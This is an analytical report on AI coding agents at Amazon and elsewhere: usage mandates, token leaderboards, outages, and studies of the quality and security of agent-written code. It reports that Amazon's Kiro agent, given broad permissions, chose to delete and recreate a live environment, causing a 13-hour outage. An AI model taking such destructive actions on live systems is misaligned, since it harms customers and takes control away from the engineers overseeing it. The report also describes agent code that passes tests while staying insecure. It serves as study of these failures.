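He and colleagues had no record of outages at the company they studied. More is known about outages at Amazon, because employees showed internal documents to reporters and the company disputed their reporting. Amazon also pressed its engineers to adopt AI, but the figures that caused trouble there measured how much engineers used it, not how many changes they merged.

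### The push to use Kiro

Amazon released its own coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. In October it marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" in its internal guidance, and in November a memo made Kiro the "recommended" tool, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Tells Its Engineers* (2025). Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reported that the memo also ruled out support for further outside tools. Employees kept asking for Codex and Claude, and Amazon eventually gave in, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

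Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. An engineer could meet that target with one small task a week. In early 2026, internal leaderboards began to track employees' use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of one. Token counts were a more demanding measure because an agent uses more tokens the longer it works. Some staff responded by running needless jobs through MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees also admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the rankings, and one had done so after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

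Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching the counts anyway, Fortune (2026) reports. The company closed the best-known leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May. Amazon told Fortune that KiroRank was a beta version used by only some employees, and that the company discourages judging developers' productivity by tokens. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president for Amazon's e-commerce systems, told employees, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI".

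### Outages in late 2025

The Financial Times linked Amazon's AI tools to outages in February 2026 and again in March. Amazon published a rebuttal each time, on 20 February and 11 March, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Many details are still missing for all but one of the incidents.

| | What changed | Who approved it | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
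| Before December 2025 | Not public, but Amazon's Q Developer assistant was involved | No second person | A system outside Amazon's cloud business, according to Amazon | Not public |
| Mid-December 2025 | Kiro set out to delete and recreate a live environment | Engineers let Kiro act, with no second person | Cost Explorer, in one region of mainland China | 13 hours |
| 5 March 2026 | "A software code deployment", according to Amazon | Not public | Checkout, prices and account pages on the shopping site | 6 hours |

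Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use Cost Explorer to track their spending. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers allowed Kiro to change the tool, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person running them. Engineers would normally need a second person's approval for such a change, but in this case they did not.

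Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon considers AI's involvement a coincidence because any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over what to call the cause. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious plan from Kiro would have prevented the deletion that led to the outage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible on either account. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Nobody outside the company can check this without figures for how often changes go wrong with and without those tools, and Amazon has a commercial interest in the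 claim because it sells Kiro to other businesses.

The earlier incident is harder to assess. Amazon told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. These statements are compatible, and together they confirm a second incident.

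Both were small. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took many well-known services offline, came from an error in the system that translates web addresses and had nothing to do with AI coding tools. The public record also doesn't show that anyone believed a false success report. In December, engineers let an agent act without checking its plan, which is closer to the hasty approvals in Wu and colleagues' survey.

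### The March outages

Four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week in March 2026. During the worst, more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

Treadwell asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that was normally optional. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common features. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) treats the deletion as an attempt to hide AI's role in the incidents. It could equally have been a correction, if whoever edited the note found that AI had contributed less than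 the first draft suggested.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not identify this incident in its statement, so it is unclear whether it was the six-hour outage.

"AI-written code" is a narrower category than "AI-assisted changes", which can include changes an engineer makes by hand on an AI tool's advice. Amazon's denial and the briefing note could therefore both be right about that incident, but they conflict over whether there was a trend. Amazon says the engineer was acting on wrong advice from an AI tool, yet it calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let one team's error spread too far. This is the clearest case of overtrust in the Amazon record, although the engineer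 may have had no obvious reason to suspect that the wiki was out of date.

### How counting usage could discourage review

None of the reporting on Amazon measures whether token rankings led engineers to review less. The argument that they would is based on incentives. A token ranking gives an engineer credit for every task an agent runs, however poor the result. Reviewing the result doesn't improve the engineer's rank, and it takes time that could go to starting another task. If the code fails months later, someone on another team may have to fix it, and the engineer's rank stays the same.

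Suppose an engineer has six hours a day for agent tasks, each of which takes 20 minutes to set up and 40 minutes to review. Skipping review raises the engineer's output from six tasks a day to 18 and uses about three times as many tokens. If one task in ten contains a defect and review catches eight defects in ten, skipping it also raises the number of defects that get through from 0.12 a day to 1.8. If each defect takes a colleague five hours to fix, repairs go from 0.6 hours a day to 9. The company might still benefit if the 12 extra tasks were valuable enough. But the engineer has no reason to work that out, because the extra tasks raise their ranking and someone else does the repairs.

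Amazon staff ran pointless tasks to climb a ranking, which is good evidence for the first step of this argument, that rankings reward volume. The case is weak evidence for the other two steps. Pointless tasks waste money, but their output may never reach the product, so nobody has to review it. No report connects a high-ranking engineer with an outage, and the December outage came before the token leaderboards. The best evidence on later failures comes from Meta, but it is only one developer's impression. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the developer blamed some outages on colleagues who seemed to care more about generating large amounts of code than about quality.

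Ranking engineers by token count doesn't discourage all checking, because an engineer who asks a second agent to review the first one's code uses more tokens and moves up. The count leaves out only the time people spend reading the code themselves.

Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, according to heise. This should end pointless tasks, but developers still won't be rewarded for reading the code unless the measure also includes how well they checked it.

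In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its engineers that concedes much of the case against such measures. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls counts of tokens, AI adoption, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warns against using them as targets. A count of reviews, for example, rewards silent approvals as much as careful reading. Terkowitz nevertheless says that the measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Any such correlation may exist only because strong teams adopt new tools sooner. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, the memo also encourages managers to look at the top and bottom tenth of AI users on their teams and ask whether the heaviest users are producing correspondingly more. The memo calls it "a finding, not a failing" when an engineer can explain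 why AI does not help with their work.

### Mandates at other companies

Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees in 2025 that using AI was "a baseline expectation" and that teams had to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more people. A team that can't hire because of this test has fewer people to review what its agents write, although the test itself does not reward volume. Osmonbekov reports that by September 2026 Lütke was complaining about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

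In 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. The rule was harsh, but an engineer could satisfy it without generating much code.

*Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) cites an engineering manager at Meta who said that managers there consider token use when they compare engineers' performance. Low token use alone doesn't hurt an engineer, but it makes a weak record look worse. An employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million for each of Meta's roughly 85,000 workers. Meta took the leaderboard down in April 2026 after press reports about it.

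Orosz lists Uber as another company that tracks token use in performance reviews. Uber found that engineers who use agents on at least 20 days a month open 52% more pull requests than other engineers, and its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, cited heavy users as proof of a change in productivity. The comparison doesn't measure the quality of the pull requests, and the heavy users may already have opened more before they had agents. Uber spent its whole token budget for 2026 in four months, according to heise.

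Amazon and Meta have each withdrawn a usage ranking built by employees, but both companies remained interested in the numbers. The reported reasons for the withdrawals were cost and embarrassment, not defects in code.

### The sign-off rule

The Financial Times also reported, based on the March briefing note, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. But Amazon told Rogelberg that these engineers do not need senior sign-off, and said in its public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

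Amazon seems to have tightened its controls. Treadwell wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg describes. According to NDTV, Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that requires engineers to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. If those requirements apply to every change, whether or not AI was used, they are consistent with Amazon's denial. It is unclear from the public record whether the narrower rule for junior engineers ever took effect.

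The sign-off rule is attractive because it makes a second person answerable for each change, whereas the developers in Hua's study mostly accepted their own agents' work. A senior engineer is also more likely to know which other systems depend on the code. Orosz suggests that less experienced engineers may have caused the outages by trusting AI output too much, but this is a guess, since neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has said how senior the engineers were.

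The sign-off rule adds work for senior engineers, who have the least time to spare. On a team of eight junior and two senior engineers, if each junior submits ten AI-assisted changes a week and a proper review takes half an hour, each senior spends 20 hours a week on reviews. If AI doubles the juniors' output, reviews fill the seniors' entire 40-hour week. They must then let changes queue or read faster. At three minutes per change, each senior would need only four hours a week, but the person named as responsible for the code would know little about it.

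Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January, Roytburg reports. Many of the first group were middle managers, and it is unclear how many people qualified to review code were among them.

Amazon's top security engineer argues that human approval breaks down with repetition because people are not consistent, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026). That fits the finding that reviewers of agents' code approve more and comment less as they gain experience.

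The rule would also be hard to apply. It relies on engineers to disclose that AI helped them, and those who want to avoid waiting for sign-off have a reason not to. If Amazon met its 80% target, most of its developers would be using AI every week, so the rule could cover most of what junior engineers write. It might not have prevented the December outage, in which an agent acted directly on a live system. The peer review that Amazon introduced for access to such systems addresses that failure more directly.

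No published evidence shows whether senior sign-off reduced outages at Amazon. A drop in outages after March would be weak evidence that it did, because the 90-day reset and the other new controls could also explain the drop. Amazon could learn more by comparing outages and senior engineers' review hours between the 335 systems in the reset and similar systems outside it.

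## What happens to agent-written code after merging

Most faults in merged code do far less damage than an outage at Amazon and can take months to surface. Researchers look for signs of these faults in later changes to the code, such as reverts and extensive rewrites.

### Five agents compared over 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five coding agents with human developers. It used 33,596 agent pull requests from the AIDev subset of popular projects and 4,027 human pull requests from 810 projects where agents also worked. Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days and looked for reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file each pull request had changed most.

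| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 6.1% | Lower |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% | Not significant |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% | Not significant |
| Copilot | 76 | 12.5% | Not significant |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% | Higher |
| People | 52 | 11.5% | |

Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent wrote the code, but the revert rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The revert comparison includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, while only 9,750 pull requests from all the agents came from the 810 shared projects. At least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests therefore came from projects that contributed no human pull requests, and some projects revert more than others. Kraishan also doesn't describe checking that each revert undid the pull request in question rather than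 another change to the same file. Files that change often will collect more reverts regardless of who wrote the code, which may help explain why even the human rate is above 11%.

Kraishan found a negligible difference between Claude Code and people in the number of follow-up commits. Claude Code had the fewest per 100 lines changed, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3 for people, but nearly all of that gap comes from dividing by size, because its pull requests were almost ten times as long. Multiplying each rate by the median length gives roughly 2.5 commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

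Kraishan also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for text patterns that often accompany security flaws, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Codex produced more than half of the agents' pull requests, so the 2.9% largely reflects its rate. Among the agents, Cursor had the lowest rate, at 1.6%, and Claude Code the highest, at 9.5%, though longer pull requests give a pattern more chances to appear.

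The agents also differed in style. Codex left fewer overlong lines and "TODO" notes than people did. Claude Code wrote the most heavily branched code, typically with four levels of nested logic where the others had three. Its pull requests also waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours against one to four for the other agents. Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews, averaging 3.6 each where records existed. Those records covered only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and none of those written by people, so they can't show whether reviewers treated agents differently from people.

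### Rework in the first three weeks

Popescu and colleagues got a less favourable result for agents. From their collection of about 110,000 pull requests, they drew 1,560 commits by people and 1,560 by each of five agents, with Google's Jules in place of Cursor. They checked how many of the added lines were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks.

Nearly half of the human commits still had every added line after three days, and the share was lower for every agent at all three times measured. The differences were small. In a random pairing of a human commit with one from the agent that compared worst, the human commit was only 14 percentage points more likely than the agent's to have kept more of its lines. Agents' commits, especially Claude Code's, also had more churn.

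Kraishan found the least follow-up work for Claude Code, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the result from Popescu and colleagues. Kraishan counted commits to a single file, while Popescu and colleagues counted changed lines. If a developer rewrites a whole file in one commit, that counts as one follow-up by Kraishan's measure and nearly total churn by the other. The projects also differed. Kraishan's all had more than 100 stars, while most of the agents' pull requests in the larger collection came from projects with none.

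Popescu and colleagues measured churn from the agent's first commit, which comes before the merge. If a reviewer asked for corrections on the second day, those corrections count as churn, even though they are a sign that review was working. Such corrections may explain part of their finding that most rework happened within a few days. They can't explain all of it, because developers merged many of these pull requests within an hour.

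Churn is also hard to interpret without knowing why people changed the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) summarises two studies that looked at the reasons. In one, developers changed AI-generated files mostly to extend features and human-written files mostly to fix bugs. In the other, agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as people's but received corrective maintenance at 1.49 times the rate. This higher rate of corrective maintenance is closer to evidence of hidden defects, since somebody had to find a fault before correcting it. The earliest warnings about churn came from GitClear, which sells code-measurement tools and so benefits when managers worry about it.

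### Projects that adopted Cursor

Following individual changes can miss what happens to a project as a whole. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that had never added such a file but had the same main programming language and similar recent activity. They used a version of difference-in-differences to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, based on the months before adoption and the comparison projects.

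The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, lines added rose three- to fivefold and commits rose by 55%. In the second month, commits were up by 14.5%, and after that neither measure showed a significant gain. Averaged over the period after adoption, lines added were up by 29% and commits had barely changed.

Two measures of code quality worsened and stayed worse. Warnings from SonarQube, a static analysis program that checks code for likely problems without running it, rose by 30%. A complexity score, which increases when code branches and increases faster when branches are nested, rose by 42%. Duplicated code did not rise significantly.

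These are totals for each project, and a project with more code will usually have more warnings. In a second model that accounted for codebase size, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from writing more code, while some of the extra complexity comes from how Cursor's users wrote it.

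About 380 of the adopters also showed signs of other AI tools, mainly Copilot. The estimates therefore compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI. The effects were somewhat larger in projects without signs of other AI tools.

### Whether complexity slows later work

Complexity could slow a project by giving developers more cases to consider. Suppose the shop's discount comes to depend on five yes-or-no conditions: the order total, membership, a coupon, a sale and the customer's country. That makes 32 possible combinations. A developer who adds a sixth condition has to work out what should happen in 64, and any they overlook could become a hidden defect.

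He et al. tested the idea by relating each project's complexity in one month to the number of lines its developers added in the next. For every 1% of extra complexity, developers added about 0.72% fewer lines. They report that doubling complexity would cut the lines added by 64.5%, but this seems to be a mistake. The coefficient of −0.718 implies multiplying output by 2 to the power −0.718, or 0.61, a cut of 39%. The 64.5% is the increase that would follow from halving complexity.

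On the corrected figure, the 42% rise in complexity would reduce later output by about 22%, which is substantial but far too small to explain why a threefold gain vanished within two months. In this model, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's benefit. The researchers suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing the configuration file, which supports that explanation.

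The study gives some evidence that complexity slows later work. Its model uses complexity from two and three months earlier to test whether complexity causes the slowdown, which works only if those older values have no other connection with later output. A project nearing completion, for example, might be complex and also need little new code. Adding fewer lines also doesn't always mean that work has slowed, because a developer who spends a month simplifying existing code may delete more than they write.

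### Warnings that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now and make later work harder. They collected 302,600 commits that carried the mark of an AI tool, from 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit, and counted a warning as new if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. Then they checked whether each new warning remained in the project's latest version.

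The 484,366 new issues found were concentrated in 9.1% of the commits, which averaged 17.5 issues each. About 89% were code smells, signs of poor design or untidiness such as an unused variable. Another 6% were likely errors, and 5% were possible security problems. Only about one commit in 180 introduced a likely error.

One of those errors was in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, where the agent Devin passed a function a variable, `cache`, that was not defined at that point in the program. Python raises this kind of error only when it runs the faulty line, so the defect can stay hidden. The maintainers fixed it 42 days later.

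Overall, 22.7% of the issues that Liu and colleagues could trace were still present at the end. One might expect the share to fall steadily with age as developers got round to repairs, but it didn't:

| Age of the issue | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

Developers may fix most issues soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest, but this is only a guess, because the age groups come from different projects and models. An issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted the file, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem.

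AI tools also removed technical debt, fixing slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). But they introduced more security issues than they fixed, about 1.5 for every one fixed, and they also introduced more likely errors than they fixed.

Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison group because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human sample would include some AI-written code. That reason is sensible, but without such a group the figures can't show whether people would have left fewer issues behind. The total of more than 100,000 surviving issues had been growing quickly, but it would grow with the number of AI commits even if their quality stayed the same.

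### Code handed to a second developer

The best contrary evidence comes from a controlled experiment in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether code written with AI is harder for somebody else to extend. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and ran in two phases in late 2024 and early 2025.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java website for finding recipes. They produced 39 working versions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and had to make the search account for cost, without being allowed to use AI.

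| | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending other code |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though the AI-assisted code did slightly better on time and code quality. Among the developers who first wrote the code, those who used AI had a median completion time 31% shorter than those who didn't. In this experiment, saving that time did not make the next developer's work measurably harder.

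The null result does not rule out a real effect. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a large effect and only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. About half of all participants worked with interruptions, so many of the times are their own estimates.

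The problem found in the Cursor projects also showed up faintly here. Developers extending AI-assisted code made an already complicated method worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for the other group, usually by adding another branch to the search. But they also simplified complicated methods more often (20% against 9%), and the overall quality scores were almost equal. Those scores come from CodeScene, which sells code analysis tools and employs the study's lead author, but the time measurements don't depend on its product.

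### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tools studied. Borg's participants mostly used Copilot and ChatGPT. Some let the AI write most of their code, but the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to a fully autonomous agent. The Cursor projects had adopted a tool that can edit many files at once, and developers may read such a change less closely than suggestions of a few lines each.

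The size of the job matters at least as much. The recipe website had about 2,500 lines of code, and each participant extended it once. An unnecessary branch does little harm in a program that small. In a real project, other people build on that branch for months, and defects can grow when agents work repeatedly on the same code. The experiment could not have detected this harm. The Cursor study could, but it had no control over who adopted the tool or why.

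Code first written by a Java expert ended up 0.16 points better after the second developer's work than code first written by a beginner. Using AI improved the result by 0.10 points when the first author was a habitual AI user, and by almost nothing when they had little experience with it. Quality may therefore hold steady at a company whose best engineers use agents but decline at another company using the same tool. Open-source records rarely show how skilled the person behind a pull request was, or whether they gave the agent only easy work.

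The studies also use different definitions of a defect. Borg and colleagues accepted only solutions that passed a set of acceptance tests, which removed the most obviously broken code before the second developers saw it. They then measured how easy the working code was to extend. Liu and colleagues counted an unused variable as an issue, though it may never cause trouble. The same code could therefore do well in the first study and badly in the second.

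### Why hidden defects are hard to count

None of these studies counts hidden defects directly, because nobody has noticed them yet. The shop's faulty discount code shows what the usual measures miss:

| Measure | Does the faulty discount raise it? | What can raise it without a defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Only if someone notices and undoes the change | The shop drops the promotion |
| Churn | Only when someone rewrites the line | The discount goes up to 15% |
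| Static warnings | No, since the code is valid | An unused variable |
| Complexity | No, since the function is one line long | A rule that really is complicated |

Revert rates are also a weak measure of code quality because they depend on how hard people look for defects. Suppose two teams each merge 1,000 changes. The first team's changes contain 60 defects, and it notices and reverts half of them. The second team's contain 100, and it notices and reverts 30%. Both teams record 30 reverts, but the first has 30 hidden defects and the second has 70. If developers start to trust their agents more and check less, the revert rate can stay level or even fall while the code gets worse. The flat revert rate at the company that doubled its merged pull requests therefore may not mean that its code quality held steady.

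Codex had a good record in Kraishan's comparison, but developers usually merged its pull requests almost at once, and few had any recorded review. Codex may have made fewer mistakes or done simpler jobs, and its users may also have been less likely to find the mistakes it made.

Churn can be a good sign, since developers tend to revise code that people use and may leave a bad feature alone because nobody wants it. A defect also produces no churn if the code containing it never changes.

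Static warnings are easier to collect than to interpret. An early version of one of Kraishan's search patterns flagged ordinary import statements as a security problem, which inflated the count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 99 warnings by hand and found that 86% described the code correctly, but most of what they described was untidiness. No general-purpose tool can check whether the code discounts whole orders, as the shop intended, because that rule exists only in the request.

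A more direct method would be to pick merged changes at random and test each one against the original request, much more thoroughly than the first reviewer did. At an hour each, 200 changes would take one person about five weeks. If ten were faulty, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 9%, plus whatever the second check had missed. The range is wide, but it would measure defects directly, and a company could repeat the exercise to see whether the rate was rising.

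## Security flaws that pass tests and review

A customer of the online shop may eventually notice an overcharge, but honest customers rarely discover a security flaw, because exploiting one usually takes a request they would have no reason to make. Developers therefore get even less feedback on whether their code is secure than on whether it works, and those who trust an agent's code too much may first learn of a flaw when an attacker exploits it.

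### An early experiment on confidence

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested whether an AI assistant makes people's code less secure and whether they notice. The researchers analysed results from 47 participants, 85% of them students. They had randomly assigned 33 to use an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague, and graded the other five.

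| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

AI users did worse on four tasks, but the percentages are imprecise because the other group had only 14 people. After adjusting for experience, Perry and colleagues found that access to AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all tasks, though this fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.056). The database result is also weaker than it looks. In the paper's text, 36% of AI users and 7% of the others wrote code that would let an attacker insert extra database commands, but the paper's table gives 21% for the others.

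On every task, AI users on average rated their own answers as more secure than participants without AI rated theirs. AI users who gave insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than those who gave secure ones. On the folder task, their average trust was 4.0, against 1.5 for those with secure answers. One participant received insecure code for signing messages, added a missing import, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed them.

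Trust may have made people careless, or people who knew more about security may have both trusted the assistant less and written safer code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment observed participants' scepticism but did not assign it, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The assistant was also very different from today's agents. It ran on an early OpenAI model called Codex, a name the company later reused for its coding agent, and it often answered in JavaScript when people wanted C. It could not edit files or run anything, so participants had to copy its code into their own. Agents now write far better code, but developers see less of it as it is added to their projects. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that many developers let agents act without asking for approval.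 The 2022 percentages are therefore a poor guide to current tools, and the confidence gap could now be smaller or larger.

### Weaknesses in agents' pull requests

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) looked for security weaknesses in 4,022 of the agent pull requests in AIDev. The study covered only files where mistakes tend to be dangerous, such as those that control automatic builds, set up servers or hold passwords. Two AI models read the added lines, and a weakness counted if either model flagged it. In a sample that people also checked, 91% of the models' flags were right, and the models found 78% of the weaknesses people had marked.

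The models flagged at least one weakness in 38.9% of the pull requests. The rate ranged from 34.9% for Codex to 45.5% for Copilot, and was 53.6% for pull requests of 1,000 lines or more. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that the models flagged about 36% of build workflows and Dockerfiles (instructions for packaging software) but only 2.2% of application settings files. The researchers' own poster gives 87.6% for build and Docker files, perhaps because it counts them differently.

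The headline rate makes most of these weaknesses sound more alarming than they are. About 82% concerned the supply chain, the outside software a project depends on. For example, a build file might download the latest version of a tool instead of a fixed one. If an attacker takes over that tool, the next build will run the attacker's code even though nobody has changed the project. This is a real risk, but an attacker can't exploit it without first compromising the tool. Another 9.6% gave programs more permissions than they needed, for example by running them as an administrator. Weaknesses involving passwords and keys made up only 3.4% of the total, but nearly all of the critical ones.

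Projects didn't necessarily merge the flagged pull requests. If reviewers treated them like any others, they probably merged more than half, based on the agents' overall merge rates in the same dataset. The 38.9% applies only to pull requests that touch risky files, and it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their work with agents. They ran a program that detects likely vulnerabilities on the code before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves and 0.15 for code that a person and an agent wrote together.

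We would expect that last figure if developers who work on the code themselves catch an agent's mistakes. But the jobs developers hand over entirely may also be of a different kind, such as building a new web application, where there are more chances to introduce a vulnerability. By contrast, Kraishan found fewer suspicious patterns in agents' pull requests than in people's. The mix of agents may explain part of the conflict, since Codex dominated Kraishan's sample, while about 69% of *SWE-chat*'s data came from Claude Code, which did worst in Kraishan's search.

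Even work on security can introduce new flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests by agents and found recurring weaknesses, including code that lets users access files they shouldn't.

### Live credentials that reviewers missed

A credential is a password or key that lets a program use another service, such as a payment provider. Anyone who can read a project's code can copy a credential written into it. Sakib and colleagues labelled 272 suspected credentials in the agents' pull requests and found that 74 were genuine and live. People had introduced 50 of these (67.6%) and agents 24 (32.4%). Bots and human reviewers together missed 81.1% of the 74 before merging.

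Only 14 of the 74 drew a warning, and according to the poster, all 14 warnings came from automated tools. If that list is complete, no human reviewer reported a live credential. A chart on the poster labels some of the other 60 "silently removed", so somebody may have noticed those keys and deleted them without comment. But a deleted key remains in the project's Git history and still works until its owner cancels it.

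Weak review is therefore a problem for human code as well as agent code. A reviewer who skims a pull request because the agent usually does good work will also skim the lines a colleague added. The human share may be somewhat overstated if the researchers relied on account names, since some agents commit under their developer's name. The larger human share also doesn't mean people are more careless, because they are more likely to have the real keys, while an agent can often only write a placeholder.

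The researchers suggest that developers may have become less vigilant, and the explanation in the blog post is review fatigue. The count of missed credentials can't establish either explanation, because people leaked keys long before they had agents. A similar count from projects that don't use agents would show whether review has become worse.

### Why passing tests says little about security

Most tests check that a program does what it should. A vulnerability is usually something extra that the program also allows, so code can do everything the developer asked for and still be unsafe. Suppose the shop asks an agent for a page where customers can look up an order:

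```python
@app.get("/orders/<int:order_id>")
@login_required
def show_order(order_id):
    order = Order.query.get_or_404(order_id)
    return order.to_dict()

def test_customer_sees_order():
    log_in("ana")  # order 17 belongs to Ana
    assert get("/orders/17").status_code == 200
```

The line `@login_required` blocks anyone who hasn't logged in. The test confirms that Ana can open order 17, and it runs every line of the function. But the function takes the order number from the URL and never checks that the order belongs to the logged-in user. Ben can log in to his own account, change the number in the URL to 17, and read Ana's home address and purchases.

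The fix is to add a check before the `return` line, with a test in which the wrong person asks:

```python
    if order.customer_id != current_user.id:
        abort(404)

def test_customer_cannot_see_other_orders():
    log_in("ben")
    assert get("/orders/17").status_code == 404
```

Ben now gets the same "not found" answer he would get for an order that doesn't exist. The new test will also fail if a later edit removes the check.

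If the shop has 1,000 customers and 5,000 orders, there are five million ways to pair a customer with an order. The page should work for the 5,000 pairs in which the order belongs to the customer and refuse the other 4,995,000. The agent's test tried one of the 5,000 valid pairs. Trying any invalid pair would have exposed the flaw, but somebody has to think of testing one.

A reviewer can look for this flaw by finding each identifier that comes from a request, then finding the line that checks whether the user is entitled to the record. This is harder than spotting a mistake because the diff contains no wrong line, and the check could legitimately be elsewhere in the project. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that finding a vulnerability may require reading code that the pull request did not change. It describes a similar case in which a reviewer rightly blocked a change but missed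 the flaw, which gave users access across projects. A developer who fixed only the reviewer's complaints could resubmit the change with the flaw still in it.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) collected 170 examples of what they call silent failures, in which an agent's code passes the available functional checks but is insecure. They ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks, most of them repairs to insecure code. Automated security checks flagged 252 suspicious results from 1,030 runs, and the researchers reviewed each by hand.

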